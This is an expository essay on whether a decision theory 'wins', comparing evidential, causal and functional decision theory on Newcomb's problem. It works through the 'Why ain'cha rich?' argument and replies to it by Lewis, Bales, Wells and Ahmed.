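# What It Means for a Decision Theory to Win

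## Newcomb's problem and the three rules compared on it

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given her beliefs and preferences. A decision theory is a rule for identifying which of the options open to her is rational to take. Philosophers have proposed several such rules, which agree about most ordinary choices but disagree about a few unusual ones. In those cases, people often defend a rule by pointing out that its followers end up better off than those who follow its rivals. On this view, a good decision theory is one whose followers win, meaning that they get a better outcome by their own preferences, according to some stated measure.

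The slogan "Rational agents should WIN" comes from *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, a 2008 blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence. The post is now on the site Read the Sequences. Winning in his sense need not be selfish, since someone who cares about other people wins by making them happy. Philosophers normally work out which choice is reasonable and only then look at how reasonable people fare. Yudkowsky proposed to look first at the agents who leave with a lot of money, build a theory of which agents those tend to be, and let that theory settle what "reasonable" means. He granted that this was not a knockdown argument against the view he was attacking.

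Yudkowsky restated the slogan more carefully in a follow-up, *Rationality is Systematized Winning* (2009), after many readers took it as a promise that anyone who calls himself a rationalist will get whatever he wants. He wrote that if a supposedly irrational agent outdoes you systematically and predictably, you should reconsider what you count as rational. Those two adverbs exclude luck. A lottery winner ends up richer than nearly everybody who refused to buy a ticket, but nobody infers that buying one was wise. The claim therefore compares what the followers of different rules can expect. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later used the same standard to argue for a decision theory of their own. Their critic Wolfgang Schwarz reports in *On Functional Decision Theory* that they think the rationality of a pattern of behaviour should be measured by how good it is for the agent.

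### Utility, expected utility and dominance

A *utility* is a number that represents how much an agent wants an outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes she wants more. Utility need not be proportional to money. Someone who needs exactly $40 for the last train home may care a great deal about the first $40 and hardly at all about the next $60.

Usually she does not know which outcome an option will bring. The *expected utility* of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose she can have $40 for certain or toss a fair coin for $100 or nothing, and that in this case each dollar is worth one unit of utility to her. The toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50, which is more than 40, so she should toss.

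*Dominance* is a shortcut that needs no probabilities. Decision theorists call the ways the world might be *states*. If one option gives a better outcome than another in every state, it dominates the other, and it seems that an agent should choose it over the other.

The shortcut can go badly wrong, as an example from Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* makes plain. A student is wondering whether to study for an exam, and she writes down these utilities:

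| | She passes | She fails |
|---|---|---|
| She studies | 1 | −8 |
| She does not study | 5 | −2 |

Not studying is better in both columns, since it is more fun whether or not she passes. But she thinks she has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she does not. Studying is therefore worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying is worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study. Comparing the options column by column gives the wrong answer because the states in the table, passing and failing, depend on whether she studies.

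But "independent" is ambiguous. A state is *probabilistically* independent of an act if supposing that you do the act doesn't change the state's probability. It is *causally* independent of the act if the act has no influence on it. Passing the exam depends on studying in both senses, so the student doesn't need to distinguish them. In Newcomb's problem, the state is independent of the act in one sense but not the other.

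### The two boxes

William Newcomb, a physicist in California, devised the puzzle around 1960. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard of it from a mutual friend at a cocktail party, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), and published it in 1969 in "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". He discussed it again in *Scientific American* in 1974, in a piece that Martin Gardner printed in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*.

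You can take both of two boxes, or only the second. The first holds $1,000. A being with a superb record of predicting people's choices has already made a prediction about you and used it to decide what to put in the second box. It put in $1,000,000 if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both or let some random event decide for you. You know all of this when you choose.

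In Nozick's original version, both boxes are closed. Later writers usually make the $1,000 box transparent, which makes the problem easier to describe and, as Schmidtz and Wright (2008) point out in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, doesn't change its structure. The box that may hold the million is then called "the opaque box", and the two choices are *one-boxing* (taking only the opaque box) and *two-boxing* (taking both).

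| | The opaque box is full | The opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick gave no figure for the being's accuracy and asked only that you have enormous confidence in its predictions. Any calculation needs a number, and 99% is a common choice. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, requires the predictor to be equally accurate about people who take one box and people who take two. High overall accuracy is not enough. If 99 people in 100 take both boxes, a predictor who always predicts "both" will be right 99% of the time without any skill, and every one-boxer will get nothing. Neal also specifies that you have ample time to think after the box is closed, that you play only once, and that your utility increases in proportion to the money. Most authors leave these conditions unstated. The last is a convenience,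 because the sums could be adjusted for someone who values money differently.

Nozick gave an argument for each choice. The first is that the being has almost certainly foreseen what you will do, so you will almost certainly get $1,000 if you take both boxes and $1,000,000 if you take only the opaque one. Expected utility therefore seems to favour taking one box. The second is that the money is already in the opaque box or it is not, and two-boxing dominates because it gets you $1,000 more in either case: $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the money is there, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it is not.

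Drawing the table differently might remove the conflict. Schmidtz and Wright replace the columns "full" and "empty" with "the predictor is correct" and "the predictor is mistaken". Two-boxing then yields $1,000 if the predictor is correct and $1,001,000 if it is mistaken, while one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and $0, so neither choice dominates. Both tables describe the situation accurately, so we need a rule for choosing which one to reason from. A possible rule, based on the exam example, is to trust dominance only where the states are independent of the act. Whether the box is full is not probabilistically independent of your choice, because one-boxing is strong evidence that it is full. The rule would therefore seem to disqualify the dominance argument.

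Nozick considered this way out and rejected it because of cases like this one. A man knows that his father was one of two men, only one of whom carried a gene that kills its bearers in their thirties and also inclines them to scholarship. The man would somewhat prefer an academic career to one in baseball. Should he choose baseball because choosing scholarship would be evidence that he has the gene? Nozick thought this reasoning plainly absurd, and it is hard to disagree. The man's choice of career is evidence about who his father was, but it has no influence on it. Nozick concluded that dominance reasoning requires only causal independence, and so supports taking both boxes. He acknowledged, however, that whatever makes the baseball case clear and Newcomb's case hard might also be a reason to decide them differently.

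People tend to find one answer to the problem obvious, but they disagree about which. Of the first 148 readers who wrote to *Scientific American*, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both, by Nozick's count in Gardner's column. Most of the rest thought the situation impossible. Professional philosophers lean slightly towards taking both boxes. In a 2020 survey cited in the Wikipedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% chose both and 31.2% chose one.

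### Two formulas and a sentence

The two senses of independence give two decision theories. *Evidential decision theory* (EDT) is the rule to choose the act that gives the best expectation once you suppose that you have done it. Its formula comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey:

EDT value of act A = the sum, over all states S, of P(S | A) × u(A, S)

Here u(A, S) is the utility of doing A in state S, and P(S | A) is the probability of S given that you do A. The exam calculation above had this form. An act's value under this rule depends on everything the act is evidence of, whether or not the act causes it.

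*Causal decision theory* (CDT) is the rule to choose the act whose effects are best in expectation, holding fixed what the act cannot affect:

CDT value of act A = the sum, over all K, of P(K) × u(A, K)

Each K is a complete hypothesis about how outcomes depend causally on what you do. Newcomb's problem needs only two: the opaque box is full, or it is empty. CDT differs from EDT in using P(K) instead of P(K | A). Neal quotes the philosopher David Lewis, who insists that the agent uses the credence she had in each hypothesis before supposing anything about her act. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, express the same idea as an intervention, in which the act is imagined to be set from outside. This cuts the act's link to the disposition that the predictor examined, so the act no longer gives any evidence about the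 box.

Under *functional decision theory* (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares defend, you choose the output that would be best if every process that computes your decision gave that output. People who follow FDT take one box.

### The sums at 99 percent

Take 100 one-boxers and a predictor who is right about 99 of them. Ninety-nine leave with $1,000,000 and one leaves with nothing, for an average of $990,000. Now take 100 two-boxers. The predictor foresees 99 of them, who get $1,000 each, and misjudges one, who gets $1,001,000. Their average is

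0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $990 + $10,010 = $11,000.

These averages are also the EDT values of the two acts, because EDT weights each outcome by its probability given the act. A follower of EDT compares $990,000 with $11,000 and takes one box.

She would still one-box if the predictor were much less accurate. If its accuracy is p, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000p, and two-boxing is worth 1,000p + 1,001,000(1 − p), which simplifies to 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p. One-boxing is worth more when 2,000,000p is greater than 1,001,000, that is, when p is above 0.5005.

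| Accuracy of the predictor | EDT value of one-boxing | EDT value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 50.05% | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 51% | $510,000 | $491,000 |
| 90% | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 |

A predictor barely more accurate than a coin flip is therefore enough, if utility is proportional to money. The threshold is so low because the million is a thousand times the guaranteed sum, and a larger guaranteed sum would raise it.

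The predictor's accuracy does not affect what CDT recommends. Let q be the agent's probability that the opaque box is full. One-boxing is worth 1,000,000q. Two-boxing is worth 1,001,000q + 1,000(1 − q), which equals 1,000,000q + 1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more whatever the value of q, so a follower of CDT takes both boxes.

The two-boxer fully expects to end up with $1,000, though Nozick complained that many of his correspondents thought she was hoping to outwit the predictor. If she is confident that she will take both boxes, and knows that the predictor is 99% accurate, her q is about 0.01. She then values two-boxing at $11,000, as a follower of EDT would. They disagree about the value of one-boxing. The follower of EDT values it at $990,000, which is what one-boxers get on average. The follower of CDT values it at only $10,000, because she thinks the box is very probably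 empty already and that one-boxing would just leave the $1,000 behind.

So nobody in this dispute denies that one-boxers leave richer. What people deny is that this counts against two-boxing, as it does according to the argument from wealth (known as "Why ain'cha rich?"), on which a rule is irrational if its followers foreseeably end up poorer. After fifty-seven years of debate, Neal observes, there is still no consensus on the problem. Anyone who has to judge whether one decision theory wins against another must settle these questions:

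- Did the people who ended up rich and the people who ended up poor have the same outcomes open to them when they chose?
- Does the score belong to a single act, or to a whole theory over all the problems that its followers might meet?
- What does an agent choose: an act, a plan, or the kind of person to be?
- If a predictor works by running through your reasoning, do you also decide what happens there?
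- Which problems are a fair test, and which merely reward or punish people for holding a particular theory?
- Do the rival theories aim at different things, or do they differ only over the means that an agent may count on?
- Is there any measure of success that does not already take one side?

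## The argument that richer choosers are more rational

Arif Ahmed and Huw Price, two philosophers who defend EDT, gave a careful version of the argument from wealth in *Arntzenius on ‘Why ain’cha rich?’* (2012). Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, sets out their steps before attacking the last of them. In outline they are:

1. In Newcomb problems, one-boxing has a higher average return than two-boxing.
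2. Everyone can see this.
3. So one-boxing foreseeably does better than two-boxing.
4. So CDT commits anyone who faces Newcomb's problem to the foreseeably worse option.

Ahmed and Price then conclude that it is rational to do what CDT forbids.

The philosopher Adam Bales, who thinks that the argument cannot settle the dispute, puts the averages for a 99% accurate predictor into the premises and ends with the verdict on the chooser:

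1. One-boxers end up with $990,000 on average.
2. Two-boxers end up with $11,000 on average.
3. So one-boxers end up far richer on average.
4. The agent knows all this before she decides.
5. So it is irrational for her to take both boxes.

CDT recommends that she take both boxes, which is bad advice if the conclusion is true. The fourth premise is there because nobody should call a choice irrational based on facts the chooser could not have known.

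Causalists (followers of CDT) accept all of these premises but reject the step from "one-boxers foreseeably do better on average" to "two-boxing is irrational". In Bales's version, that step is the move to line 5. In Ahmed and Price's version it is easier to miss, because "one-boxing foreseeably does better" can mean two things. If it means only that the people who one-box will have more money, then lines 3 and 4 are true, and the disputed step comes afterwards, when Ahmed and Price call the poorer option irrational. If it means that *you* would have more money by one-boxing, then line 3 itself doesn't follow from the averages that are supposed to support it.

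### What a two-boxer would gain by switching

The argument needs a further premise to close this gap. The simplest candidate can't be right: that you should never choose as the poorer group does when you could choose as the richer group does. Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, a blog post on Ahmed's work, points out that people who fly first class are richer than most people who fly economy. Nobody should buy a first-class ticket to get rich, and neither EDT nor CDT recommends it. The passenger already knows how much money she has, so she learns nothing new about it from her choice of ticket.

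The usual mistake at this step is to treat an average over a group as the gain that one person would make by switching. Newcomb's problem invites the mistake because the difference between the groups is so large. To see what the difference consists of, it helps to borrow a formula from Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, a dialogue between a one-boxer called Erica and a two-boxer called Chloe:

Average return of A in the long run of B = the sum, over all K, of P(K | B) × u(A, K)

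There are two hypotheses K here: the opaque box is full, or it is empty. The formula takes the mixture of full and empty boxes that you would expect to face if you regularly chose B, and gives the average that A would earn from that mixture. A and B can be the same act or different ones, so at 99% accuracy there are four results:

| | Boxes that one-boxers face | Boxes that two-boxers face |
|---|---|---|
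| One-boxing earns | $990,000 | $10,000 |
| Two-boxing earns | $991,000 | $11,000 |

The argument from wealth relies on the $979,000 difference between the top left figure and the bottom right one. That difference reflects both the boxes and the act. The better supply of full boxes is worth $980,000, and the act of one-boxing costs $1,000. So the $979,000 is not what a two-boxer gives up by her choice. If she had taken only the opaque box, with the boxes as they stood, she would have been $1,000 poorer.

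Anyone who says "switch, and you will gain $979,000" and means that switching causes the gain is mistaken, but Ahmed doesn't make this mistake. According to Schwarz, he agrees that two-boxing gets you more whatever the opaque box holds, but thinks this is irrelevant. He cares about which act you would rather learn you were about to perform, given everything you know. In Newcomb's problem, the amount you would expect to get on learning this happens to equal the average for people who perform that act. In the first-class example the two differ, so he can reject the argument there, as everyone else does. Pointing out the causal mistake therefore refutes a popular form of the argument but not Ahmed's.

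### Rewards for the irrational

Allan Gibbard and William Harper gave an early causalist reply in 1978. They argued that if someone is very good at predicting behaviour and richly rewards the people he predicts will act irrationally, then irrational people will get rich, and it would be strange to infer that they had been rational all along. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), quotes the reply with approval but corrects it to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, because "rewards" suggests that the irrational act causes the payment, which a causalist denies.

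Yudkowsky objects to this reply in his post on Read the Sequences. He can imagine a being who pays people for having a certain gene, or for picking whichever option comes last in the alphabet *because* it comes last. Newcomb's predictor, by contrast, fills the box for anyone he expects to take only that box, however they reached the decision. This difference answers anyone who says that the predictor is simply prejudiced against a theory. But Gibbard and Harper need only claim that the predictor pays for an irrational act, whether or not he cares about theories or rationality, and they think that taking only the one box is irrational.

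Lewis's own reply, on behalf of two-boxers, is that "we never were given any choice about whether to have a million." With a 99% accurate predictor, the opaque box was already empty when 99 in 100 two-boxers chose, so the most they could get was $1,000, and they got it. The remaining one got $1,001,000. One-boxers mostly chose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 and took the smaller sum. Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, calls this the opportunity defence. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb’s Problem*, turns it into a general test, on which riches are a sign of rationality only among people who had an equal opportunity to succeed.

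It is still uncomfortable for a two-boxer to look at a one-boxer's money and say that she herself chose better, since she would presumably rather be the one-boxer. James Joyce discusses this in *Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), in a passage that Yudkowsky quotes at length. In Joyce's example, Rachel takes the extra $1,000 and Irene refuses it. Irene asks Rachel whether she wishes she were the type to refuse it. Joyce thinks that Rachel, though a causalist, can and should say yes, because being that type would have made her rich. She can wish for the options Irene had and still think that, with either set of options, she should take the $1,000.

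Yudkowsky finds this unacceptable. Part of what he means by rationality is that you never envy someone else's mere choice, since you could have made it yourself. You may envy a person's genes, but if you envy her decision, he thinks you should do what she did. He also warns against excuses like Rachel's. People who don't jump off cliffs do better than people who do, and it would be absurd to complain that those who don't jump started with an unfair advantage.

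The cliff is a poor parallel, though. Jumping causes the fall, so it is irrational under both EDT and CDT, and a jumper who had refrained would have been fine. But if Rachel, facing her own two boxes, had done what Irene did, she would have gotten nothing. So a million dollars separates the two women, as well as a choice. Yudkowsky would presumably answer, correctly, that the million is in Irene's box only because she is someone who makes that choice. He and Joyce disagree about whether this makes the million part of what Irene chose or part of the situation in which she chose.

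### She could see it coming

Evidentialists, who follow EDT, have an answer to all three replies. They say bad luck is an excuse only when you couldn't have known about it, and the two-boxer knew. In Gallow's dialogue, Chloe says she could have ended up with $1,001,000 and was just unlucky. Erica replies that "it was predictable that you'd get unlucky", given what Chloe chose. Over a long enough series of games, Chloe's average will almost certainly come close to her expected return, which is far lower than Erica's, so her lower winnings are too regular to be bad luck in any ordinary sense.

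This is a good answer to someone who claims the result surprised them, but Lewis says that two-boxers knew what to expect. Their excuse was that nothing they could have done would have got them more. Foreseeing a bad result is a reason against an option only if some other option would avoid it. Schwarz imagines giving a dinner at which guests with a record of endorsing CDT can order from a five-star menu, while guests with a record of endorsing EDT must choose between stale bread and rotten rat meat. An evidentialist who has heard about the arrangement can foresee a miserable evening, but she is still right to choose the bread over the rat meat.

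She would reply that the dinner is different, because she has read the menu before she orders. In Newcomb's problem you don't know what is in the opaque box, and your choice is excellent evidence about it. Ahmed's definition, as Schwarz reports it, counts an outcome as foreseeable only if the agent could foresee it from the evidence she has when she chooses. That deals with the dinner, and also with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. EDT recommends taking both boxes in that version, and people who follow it usually find no million. But once they have seen the empty box, a million is no longer a foreseeable result of anything they could do.

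To work out which option foreseeably does better under this definition, you have to calculate the EDT value of each. Schwarz therefore objects that an argument for EDT which ranks options this way has EDT as one of its premises. Wells makes the same objection to a version of the argument that relies on the principle that an option is rational if and only if it maximises expected return. "Expected return" here is just another name for the quantity that EDT maximises, so a causalist has no reason to accept the principle.

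Wells thinks evidentialists would do better to offer an inference to the best explanation. One-boxers are richer, and the best explanation is supposed to be that they follow good advice. This argument doesn't assume EDT at the start. But it has to compete with the explanation that the predictor put more money in front of one-boxers, which everyone accepts as part of the story.

### Lewis's standoff

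Lewis wanted everybody, whatever they think rationality is, to accept Gibbard and Harper's moral that a powerful enough predictor can enrich the irrational. That would be convenient for causalists, but he regretfully concluded from a short proof that the moral is not common ground.

Suppose the predictor changes his policy and now leaves a million exactly when he predicts that you will make the choice that is irrational *by the standards of EDT*. If neither choice is irrational by those standards, he leaves no million. He is as accurate as before, and you know his policy. Let a be your probability that the million is there given that you one-box, and b your probability that it is there given that you two-box. EDT values one-boxing at 1,000,000a and two-boxing at 1,000,000b + 1,000, so it favours two-boxing when a is less than b + 0.001.

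If one-boxing is the irrational choice, the predictor leaves the million for people who one-box. Then a is close to 1 and b is close to 0, which makes one-boxing rational. If two-boxing is the irrational choice, a is close to 0 and b is close to 1, which makes two-boxing rational. In both cases, by convincing you that he rewards a choice with a million, he makes that choice rational by EDT's standards. If the two choices tie, he never leaves a million, so a and b are both close to 0 and two-boxing is better by about $1,000. So no such predictor can exist.

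Lewis considers one way to avoid the proof's conclusion. Perhaps the agent is sure from the beginning that she will do whatever is rational, concludes that there is no million for her, and takes both boxes. If she is certain that she won't one-box, a is undefined and the proof can't begin. Lewis answers that someone who is already certain what she will do has stopped deliberating, so she can't have this certainty while she is still deliberating.

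A causalist can therefore say that rational people will sometimes foreseeably end up poorer through no fault in their choices, but an evidentialist can't say this about her own kind of rationality unless the riches come as a surprise. EDT keeps rationality and expected wealth together by defining a rational choice as the one with the best expectation given the choice, so a causalist will be no more impressed by this apparent advantage than by the original argument. Lewis concluded that each side could consistently keep its view, and called the result a standoff.

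### How much of a deadlock is it?

Bales defends the same verdict in a different way. He first describes an argument for CDT that he considers bad. Its premises are that what you should do depends on what difference your choice would make, and that making a difference means causing something. Its conclusion is that you should choose acts by their effects. An evidentialist can accept the first premise and reject the second, because she thinks an act makes the relevant kind of difference to whatever it is evidence of. Assuming the second premise more or less amounts to assuming CDT.

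He then shows that the argument from wealth has the same fault in reverse. Suppose people who know their own hair colour choose between a button marked "black" and a button marked "blonde". Pressing the matching button pays $1,000,000 to the black-haired and $100 to the blonde, and pressing the other button pays nothing. If 99% of each group press the matching button, those who press "black" average about $990,000 and those who press "blonde" about $99. Yet the blonde people were plainly right to press "blonde". To exclude such cases, Bales proposes that we can tell who chose rationally by comparing wealth only if everyone's circumstances were the same, apart from their decisions and whatever their decisions made a difference to.

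Both sides can accept this condition and use it to explain what goes wrong with the buttons. Pressing a button does not change your hair colour, and it gives you no evidence about it either, since you already know it. In Newcomb's problem, the two sides disagree about whether the decision makes a difference to the contents of the opaque box. If making a difference means causing, it does not, so the contents should have been the same for everyone and the comparison between rich one-boxers and poor two-boxers is unfair. If it means providing evidence, the decision does make a difference to the contents, and the comparison is fair. So the argument defeats CDT only for someone who has already given up the causal reading.

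Lewis expresses the same disagreement with two conditional sentences. One-boxers are moved by "If I take one box, I will be a millionaire". Two-boxers are moved by the conditional that they would be $1,000 poorer if they left the second box behind. Both are true of a typical two-boxer's situation as she sees it before the box is opened, and each gives a sense in which one of the choices would leave her "better off". We can't tell from the amounts of money which sense matters.

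This shows that the argument from wealth can't refute CDT on its own. It is less clear that it shows a deadlock. Every valid argument against a theory has some premise that the theory's defenders must reject. That alone doesn't make the argument circular, but it is circular if nobody could have a reason to believe the premise without already believing the conclusion. Bales shows that the averages supply no such reason, since both sides accept them. He hasn't shown that nothing else could supply one, and says only that his result hints at the possibility that no neutral argument will ever settle the matter. Schwarz goes further and says that arguments of this kind "always beg the question", including his own side's. He admits that he has no neutral justification for holding the contents of the box fixed, and adds that Ahmed has none for doing otherwise. Neither of them has found a neutral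 justification, and perhaps nobody has so far, but that doesn't show that none exists.

Bales tests his view against an attempt by Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden to break the tie. A perfect predictor, Houdini, fills three crates based on which one he expects you to take. People who take crate A get $1,000,000, while people who take crate C get nothing, because he leaves all three crates empty when he predicts C. A causalist still seems to end up choosing C. Crate B pays more than A if he predicted A, and the same otherwise, so she won't take A. Since she knows this, she can conclude that he didn't predict A. C then pays more than B if he predicted B, and the same if he predicted C.

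Hare and Hedden argue that there is no stalemate here. In Newcomb's problem, each choice does better than its rival on one of the two comparisons. With the crates, C does much worse than A on the evidential comparison and only equally well on the causal one, since a person facing three empty crates gets nothing whatever she takes. Bales replies that doing equally well is enough for the causalist. To call her choice of C irrational, you still have to reject her way of comparing.

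He is right about the committed causalist. But someone who hasn't yet chosen between the two comparisons may well find the crates more troubling for CDT than the boxes, because C has no advantage over A to set against its disadvantage. The causal comparison still gives her something to weigh on the other side, since it implies that people who took A should have taken B, which would have paid them more. Still, an argument can give an undecided person some reason to take a side even when there is a proof that an opponent can resist it.

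A comparison can also be tested without asking who got richer in Newcomb's problem. Gallow's Chloe first proposes that a choice is irrational if the alternative would have earned more in the long run that the chooser can expect to face. This gives the verdict she wants in Newcomb's problem. Erica then reminds her of a game with a black door and a white door, in which an 80% reliable predictor puts $100 behind the door he thinks you will *not* choose. If you regularly choose black, you average $20, and white would have averaged $80 in the same games. Chloe's proposal therefore makes black irrational, and the same calculation makes white irrational too. This objection doesn't assume EDT, but it leads Chloe to start revising her proposal, because she is unwilling to accept that no choice in the game is rational.

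The evidentialist's comparison can be tested in the same way, and Weatherson argues that in one case followers of EDT foreseeably end up poorer than followers of one version of CDT. So the deadlock has been shown for only one argument. It hurts the evidentialist more than the causalist, because the evidentialist offered that argument as a refutation, but it doesn't support two-boxing.

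## Whether the rich and the poor had the same opportunities

Wells illustrates his test of equal opportunity, which generalises Lewis's excuse for two-boxers, with a variant of Newcomb's problem called Bluecomb. The boxes and sums are the same, but a highly reliable observer puts the million in the opaque box if he judges that you have blue eyes, and nobody predicts your choice. Blue, who has blue eyes, one-boxes every month and makes about a million each time. Green, who has green eyes, two-boxes every month and makes about $1,000. It would be silly for Green to copy Blue, because Green already takes all the money available to him, while Blue leaves $1,000 behind every month.

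Wells then invents an "insane theory" that recommends one-boxing in Bluecomb and happens to be popular among the blue-eyed. Its followers are richer on average than anyone else because so many of them have blue eyes. EDT, by contrast, recommends taking both boxes to someone who knows her own eye colour, because she learns nothing about it from her choice.

In other cases, wealth does show who chose well. Suppose a fair coin has decided whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice, and you can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Every month, Watson takes it for free and gains $1,000 on average, while Dudley pays and loses $2,000 on average. Dudley gets the cheque as often as Watson does, so he is poorer only because of his choices. The comparison passes Wells's test because the gap doesn't reflect any systematic difference in the two men's circumstances. Wells defines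 a circumstance as one of the causal hypotheses K in the formula for CDT.

By that definition, one-boxers and two-boxers mostly choose in different circumstances. To bring out the likeness to Bluecomb, Wells supposes that the predictor relies on a brain scan for some property E, which one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. E then plays the role that blue eyes play in Bluecomb. But an evidentialist can resist the parallel. Green knows the colour of his eyes when he chooses, whereas a two-boxer doesn't know whether she has E, and her choice is strong evidence about that. Wells's definition of a circumstance makes this difference irrelevant from the start. Bluecomb shows that evidentialists need some notion of equal opportunity, but it gives them no reason to adopt the causal one.

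### A coin, a predictor and a light

In a more ambitious argument, Wells describes a problem in which, he says, followers of EDT end up poorer even though everyone has the same opportunities.

It builds on a simpler case, in which you can look inside the opaque box before you choose and must pay a fee if you would rather not. A causalist looks and takes both boxes. An evidentialist knows that once she has looked she will take both boxes, whatever she sees, and that this would be strong evidence of an empty box. If the predictor is 90% reliable, looking is worth $101,000 to her and one-boxing without looking is worth $900,000, so she would pay up to $799,000 to stay ignorant. This seems perverse. But if the fee is small she still leaves richer than the causalist, because the predictor still favours one-boxers. Wells keeps the idea of paying to avoid information and lets a coin fill the box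 instead:

1. A distributor tosses a fair coin. On heads he puts a $6,000 cheque in a box, and on tails a $4,000 invoice.
2. A predictor then predicts whether you will buy the box for $3,000 or take it for free.
3. The predictor sets a light. He turns it on if the box holds the cheque and he predicted that you would take it for free. He turns it off if it holds the invoice and he predicted that you would buy. In the other two cases he tosses a coin to decide.
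4. You either look at the light, which costs nothing, or pay $2,000 not to see it.
5. You buy the box or take it for free.

Buying gets you nothing that you couldn't have for free. To see why a follower of EDT would ever do it, suppose that the predictor is never wrong, and compare how people who have looked at the light fare:

| | Light on | Light off | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who buy | 25% of the time, averaging $3,000 | 75% of the time, averaging −$3,667 | −$2,000 |
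| People who take it for free | 75% of the time, averaging $2,667 | 25% of the time, averaging −$4,000 | $1,000 |

When the light is on, a buyer must have the cheque, because the predictor always turns the light off for a buyer with the invoice. Buying is therefore evidence of a certain $3,000 gain. People who take the box for free under the same light have the cheque only two times in three, so their expected gain is 2/3 × 6,000 − 1/3 × 4,000 = $2,667. When the light is off, people who take the box for free always have the invoice, whereas buyers have the cheque one time in three. So EDT recommends buying whatever the light shows, but by a small margin. For a 99% reliable predictor, Wells calculates about $2,900 for buying against $2,700 for taking the box for free with the light on, and −$3,700 against −$3,900 with it off. With these payoffs, EDT recommends buying only if the predictor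 is right at least about 97% of the time.

Before looking at the light, buying the box seems as foolish to an evidentialist as to everyone else, since neither choice is evidence about the coin. Wells's evidentialist, Eva, knows that she will follow EDT at each step. She expects that if she looks, she will buy the box and lose $2,000 on average. If she pays the fee, she will take the box for free and lose $1,000 on average, so she pays. His causalist, Casey, takes the box for free whatever the light shows, because buying it can't improve what is inside. She has no reason to pay the fee, and she gains $1,000 a month on average, while Eva loses $1,000.

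The coin toss had determined what was in each woman's box before the predictor did anything, and the odds were the same for both women. Wells finds no way to rebut the argument and so rejects evidential decision theory.

### Better at each step and worse overall

In the table, buyers do better than the others both when the light is on and when it is off, yet they do $3,000 worse overall. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. It happens because buyers see the light off three times in four, and everyone does badly when it is off. So the result depends on whether we compare people who saw the light in the same state or everyone who entered the game.

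An earlier argument against EDT, by the philosopher Frank Arntzenius, failed because of the same ambiguity. In his example, the Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90% of their games. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1, and a perfect predictor tells you beforehand whether your bet will win. If you know you will win, $2 is better than $1, and if you know you will lose, losing $1 is better than losing $2. EDT therefore always recommends the Red Sox, and its followers lose 70 cents a game on average. Arntzenius thought that CDT would recommend the Yankees, for an average gain of 70 cents. But among people who have heard the same announcement, those who bet on the Red Sox do better. Wells agrees with Ahmed and Price that the argument works only if we mix what the bettor knows before the announcement with what she knows after it. Wells's fee is meant to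 avoid this problem, because Eva has to decide whether to pay it before she has seen anything.

In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb’s Problem and Elsewhere*, Ahmed (2020) denies that Wells has described any decision problem in which followers of EDT end up poorer than followers of CDT with the same opportunities. He argues that Wells's example can generate four different problems, and that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in each, though followers of EDT typically have better opportunities. He also claims to have a case in which followers of CDT do worse with the same opportunities.

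Wells's story has four points at which somebody chooses. They need not coincide with Ahmed's four problems, but they show how a claim like his could be true:

- **With the light on**, buyers average $3,000 and the others $2,667. Every buyer has the cheque in front of her, and only two-thirds of the others do.
- **With the light off**, buyers average −$3,667 and the others −$4,000. A third of the buyers have the cheque, and none of the others do.
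- **After paying the fee**, followers of both theories take the box for free and do equally well.
- **At the start**, the better choice depends on what the agent expects to do later. If she expects to buy after looking, both theories tell her to pay the fee. If she expects to take the box for free either way, both tell her to keep her money.

So a follower of EDT does at least as well at every point as a follower of CDT with the same information and expectations. Eva and Casey choose differently at the start because they expect to make different choices later. According to Weatherson, Ahmed objects that the two women are not in equivalent situations at the first stage, because they have different evidence about what will happen later. A causalist who thought she was about to become an evidentialist would also pay the fee.

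Wells counts opportunities by the coin, which treats everybody alike. But if we count them among people who have seen the same light, buyers have the cheque more often, which fits Ahmed's remark that followers of EDT typically have the better opportunities. Wells's own definition of a circumstance also causes him some trouble, because it puts Casey and Eva in different circumstances at the first stage, where their outcomes depend on the present choice in different ways. If Casey keeps her $2,000, she will end up with $6,000 or −$4,000, depending on the coin. If Eva keeps hers, she will end up with $3,000 or −$7,000, because she will go on to buy the box.

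Wells can answer that nobody imposed this difference on Eva, since it comes entirely from what she will do. He gives a similar answer to the objection that Eva loses only because she can't bind herself, that is, guarantee now how she will act later. If she could write both choices on a card and have a proxy carry them out, she would follow EDT by keeping the fee and taking the box for free, and she would do as well as Casey. Wells replies that Casey can't bind herself either, and an inability they share can't explain why one of them is poorer. That is true but incomplete, because Casey doesn't need to bind herself. She can rely on her later self to do what she now wants.

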